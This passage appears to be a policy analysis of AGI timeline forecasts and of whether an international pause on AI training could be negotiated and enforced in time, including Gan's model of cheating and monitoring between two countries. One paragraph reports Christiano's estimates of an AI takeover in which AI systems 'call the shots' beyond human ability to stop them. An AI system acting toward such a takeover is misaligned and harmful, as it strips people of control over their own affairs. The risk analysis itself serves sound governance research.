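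The estimate nevertheless changed some forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. He and his colleagues now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They want an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement.

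The heads of AI laboratories expect something similar. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, a narrower forecast than his previous one (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives his date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a better than even chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028.

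| Forecaster | Month in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October | AI with the broad range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that replaces all of a company's human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November | AI that replaces all of a company's human researchers | A little under 50% in 2027 |
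| Christiano | November | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Legg | November | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028 |

Christiano has also forecast the chance of an AI takeover, which is closer to a point of no return. In a lecture that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the American military. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that his three-year estimate assumes AI companies take no proactive steps. By that estimate, governments that left the companies alone would have about an even chance of still being in charge at the end of 2029.

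Forecasts that change this quickly deserve some suspicion. By April, Kokotajlo had already moved his middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the AI-driven speed-up that they now infer from METR's report. They may have been too slow to notice what was happening, or they may now be reading too much into one heavily redacted report.

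The recent record favours the first explanation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Extending Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion would give two to nine years, although a pattern found in short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

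### The odds of signing in time

A simple calculation shows how much the deadline matters. It again assumes that Guest's two to eight years describe a lognormal distribution of negotiating times. It also assumes that the Bristol report's original one to two years is the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, although its author never said so. The last column shows each result multiplied by Guest's 40% chance of serious talks.

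| Time between the trigger and the deadline | Negotiating time | Chance of signing in time if talks are serious | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | Two to eight years | 25% | 10% |
| Three years | One to two years | Nearly 100% | 40% |
| Two years | Two to eight years | 5% | 2% |
| Two years | One to two years | 95% | 38% |
| One year | Two to eight years | Almost none | Almost none |
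| One year | One to two years | 5% | 2% |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. On these figures, someone who expects quick talks should worry mainly about whether governments will negotiate at all, as long as two years remain, while someone who expects slow talks should care much more about gaining time. Having three years instead of two multiplies the overall chance by five on Guest's numbers but hardly changes it on the numbers that assume faster talks.

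The times in the first column are counted from the trigger, which probably hasn't happened yet. If the deadline is the end of 2029 and both governments become alarmed at the end of 2027, they will have two years. If they don't act until a disaster at the end of 2028, their chance of signing in time is only 5%, even on the faster estimate.

Uncertainty about the deadline makes the slow estimate look somewhat better. If the deadline is equally likely to be one, two, three, five or ten years after the trigger, the middle value is still three years, but Guest's figures give a 40% chance of signing in time if talks are serious, and 16% overall. About 85% of that chance comes from the five-year and ten-year deadlines. A slow negotiation would therefore be worth starting even if most forecasters thought it would finish too late. Mowshowitz similarly objects both to plans that need more time than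 2027 may allow and to plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

The calculation treats the speed of talks and the deadline as independent, which they probably aren't. Leaders who can see superintelligence coming within months may negotiate much faster than Guest expected. But they would also have less time to develop inspections, and each would gain more by breaking the agreement and building superintelligence first.

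If governments won't act without inspections, the count should also include the time between signature and the first inspections. If crude inspections take six months to begin, a three-year deadline leaves two and a half years for the talks, and Guest's overall chance falls from 10% to about 5%.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a halt to training at the start of the talks would postpone the deadline. But the halt would have to last as long as the talks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that it becomes harder to sustain as they install more chips.

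Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both have stopped developing more capable AI, but the follower might secretly start again. The response window is the time the leader would have to discover this and restart before the follower catches up.

The window is at first longer than six months, because the follower does much of its catching up by learning from the leader. The closer it gets to a leader that has stopped, the less there is left to learn. If the speed of its own research stays constant, the follower catches up after T months, where

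T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is the progress it makes each month by itself. For example, suppose the gap is 100 points, learning closes 13.3% of what remains each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower gains almost 17 points in the first month. At that rate it would close the gap in six months, but it takes 12 because it learns less from the leader as the gap shrinks.

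In Gan's full model, the follower also needs 12 months at the start of the pause. But companies keep adding chips to serve their customers, and a secret project could use those chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research becomes twice as fast when computing power quadruples. The follower's research could therefore double in speed with each year of the pause, even though the gap between the two countries stayed the same.

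| Month of the pause in which cheating starts | Months the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Whether the pause holds also depends on what each country would gain by cheating. In Gan's example, each receives 2.5 points if both pause and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats successfully receives 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. With a probability q of getting caught, a country has no reason to cheat if

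2.5 ≥ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2

So q must be at least 32%. Inspectors who find secret projects at an average rate of m a month have a probability of 1 − e^(−mw) of finding one within w months. To reach 32%, they need a rate of 0.383/w a month, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

Each country gains only 1.5 points by pausing instead of racing. Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27 points per unit of m, the monitoring rate, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months, a threshold Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months of the pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

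The date moves a good deal when Gan changes the example:

| Example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
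| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matching safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. It lowers the assumed chance of a catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The figure for cheaper monitoring comes from the length of the pause in Gan's example, which is 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the pause ended.

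### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a prediction. More generally, the window in the model shrinks if the gap stays fixed while computing power grows. The model also assumes the pause starts when AI can already automate the engineering side of AI research, which had not clearly happened by December 2026.

Several assumptions probably make the pause look too easy to keep. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring leaves out the secrets they might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. A 32% chance of catching a cheater would also be too low to reassure most defence ministries. If they insisted on 90%, the critical window at Gan's original cost would be about 41 months, so the pause could never begin.

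Gan's model may also make the pause look too fragile, because it assumes that cheating succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In the same model, a leader that restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the most advanced AI first. Cheating would then succeed only if the temporary lead was itself useful, for example in allowing a cyberattack on the leader's data centres.

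Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement in this model. The payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At the 80% that Gan's technical scenario implies, the leading country would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart if the other cheats isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but the pause is then sustainable only until month 10.4. A government frightened enough to sign quickly might therefore have trouble convincing its rival that it would respond to cheating by restarting.

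### A pause that has to last four years

A four-year negotiation would run well past every date in Gan's table. Stopping training at the start makes slow talks less dangerous, but only for a while. A rough extension of Gan's equations to a four-year pause gives the leader a window of about two months at the end. Monitoring at half the original cost would sustain the pause for about three years, and sustaining it for all four would require monitoring at less than a third of the original cost.

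A negotiation of one to two years would fit the available time much better. Even if it took twenty months, the time between the interim and final Iran deals, it would end only about a month after Gan's original date, and matching safety research would more than make up the difference. Governments wouldn't necessarily abandon a pause in month 19, and Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier. But every month, each government would have more reason to suspect the other of preparing to leave.

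The most direct response is to limit new chips as well as training. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. If computing power doubled every year instead of every six months, the window would shrink about half as fast. Inspectors could enforce such a limit at the chip factories. But the limit would be expensive for AI companies, because they would have fewer new chips to serve customers. It would also preserve America's lead in computing power, which China might refuse to accept.

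If China had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. At Gan's original monitoring cost, that is too short for the pause to begin. Halving the cost could make the pause possible, because it would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months.

Better security would also help by slowing the spread of the leader's ideas. Halving the rate at which they spread adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. Plan A would have the opposite effect to better security, because it asks frontier companies to open their research. This might make cheating easier to notice, but it would also leave a cheater with less to discover.

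Cheaper monitoring has fewer political drawbacks than any of these changes, but engineers would have to start on it early. If work began only when the pause did, Scher and Thiergart's secure devices would arrive between months 24 and 36, after Gan's original date. If the designs were finished beforehand, production and installation would take about a year, so the devices could be in place while the follower still needed more than eight months to catch up.
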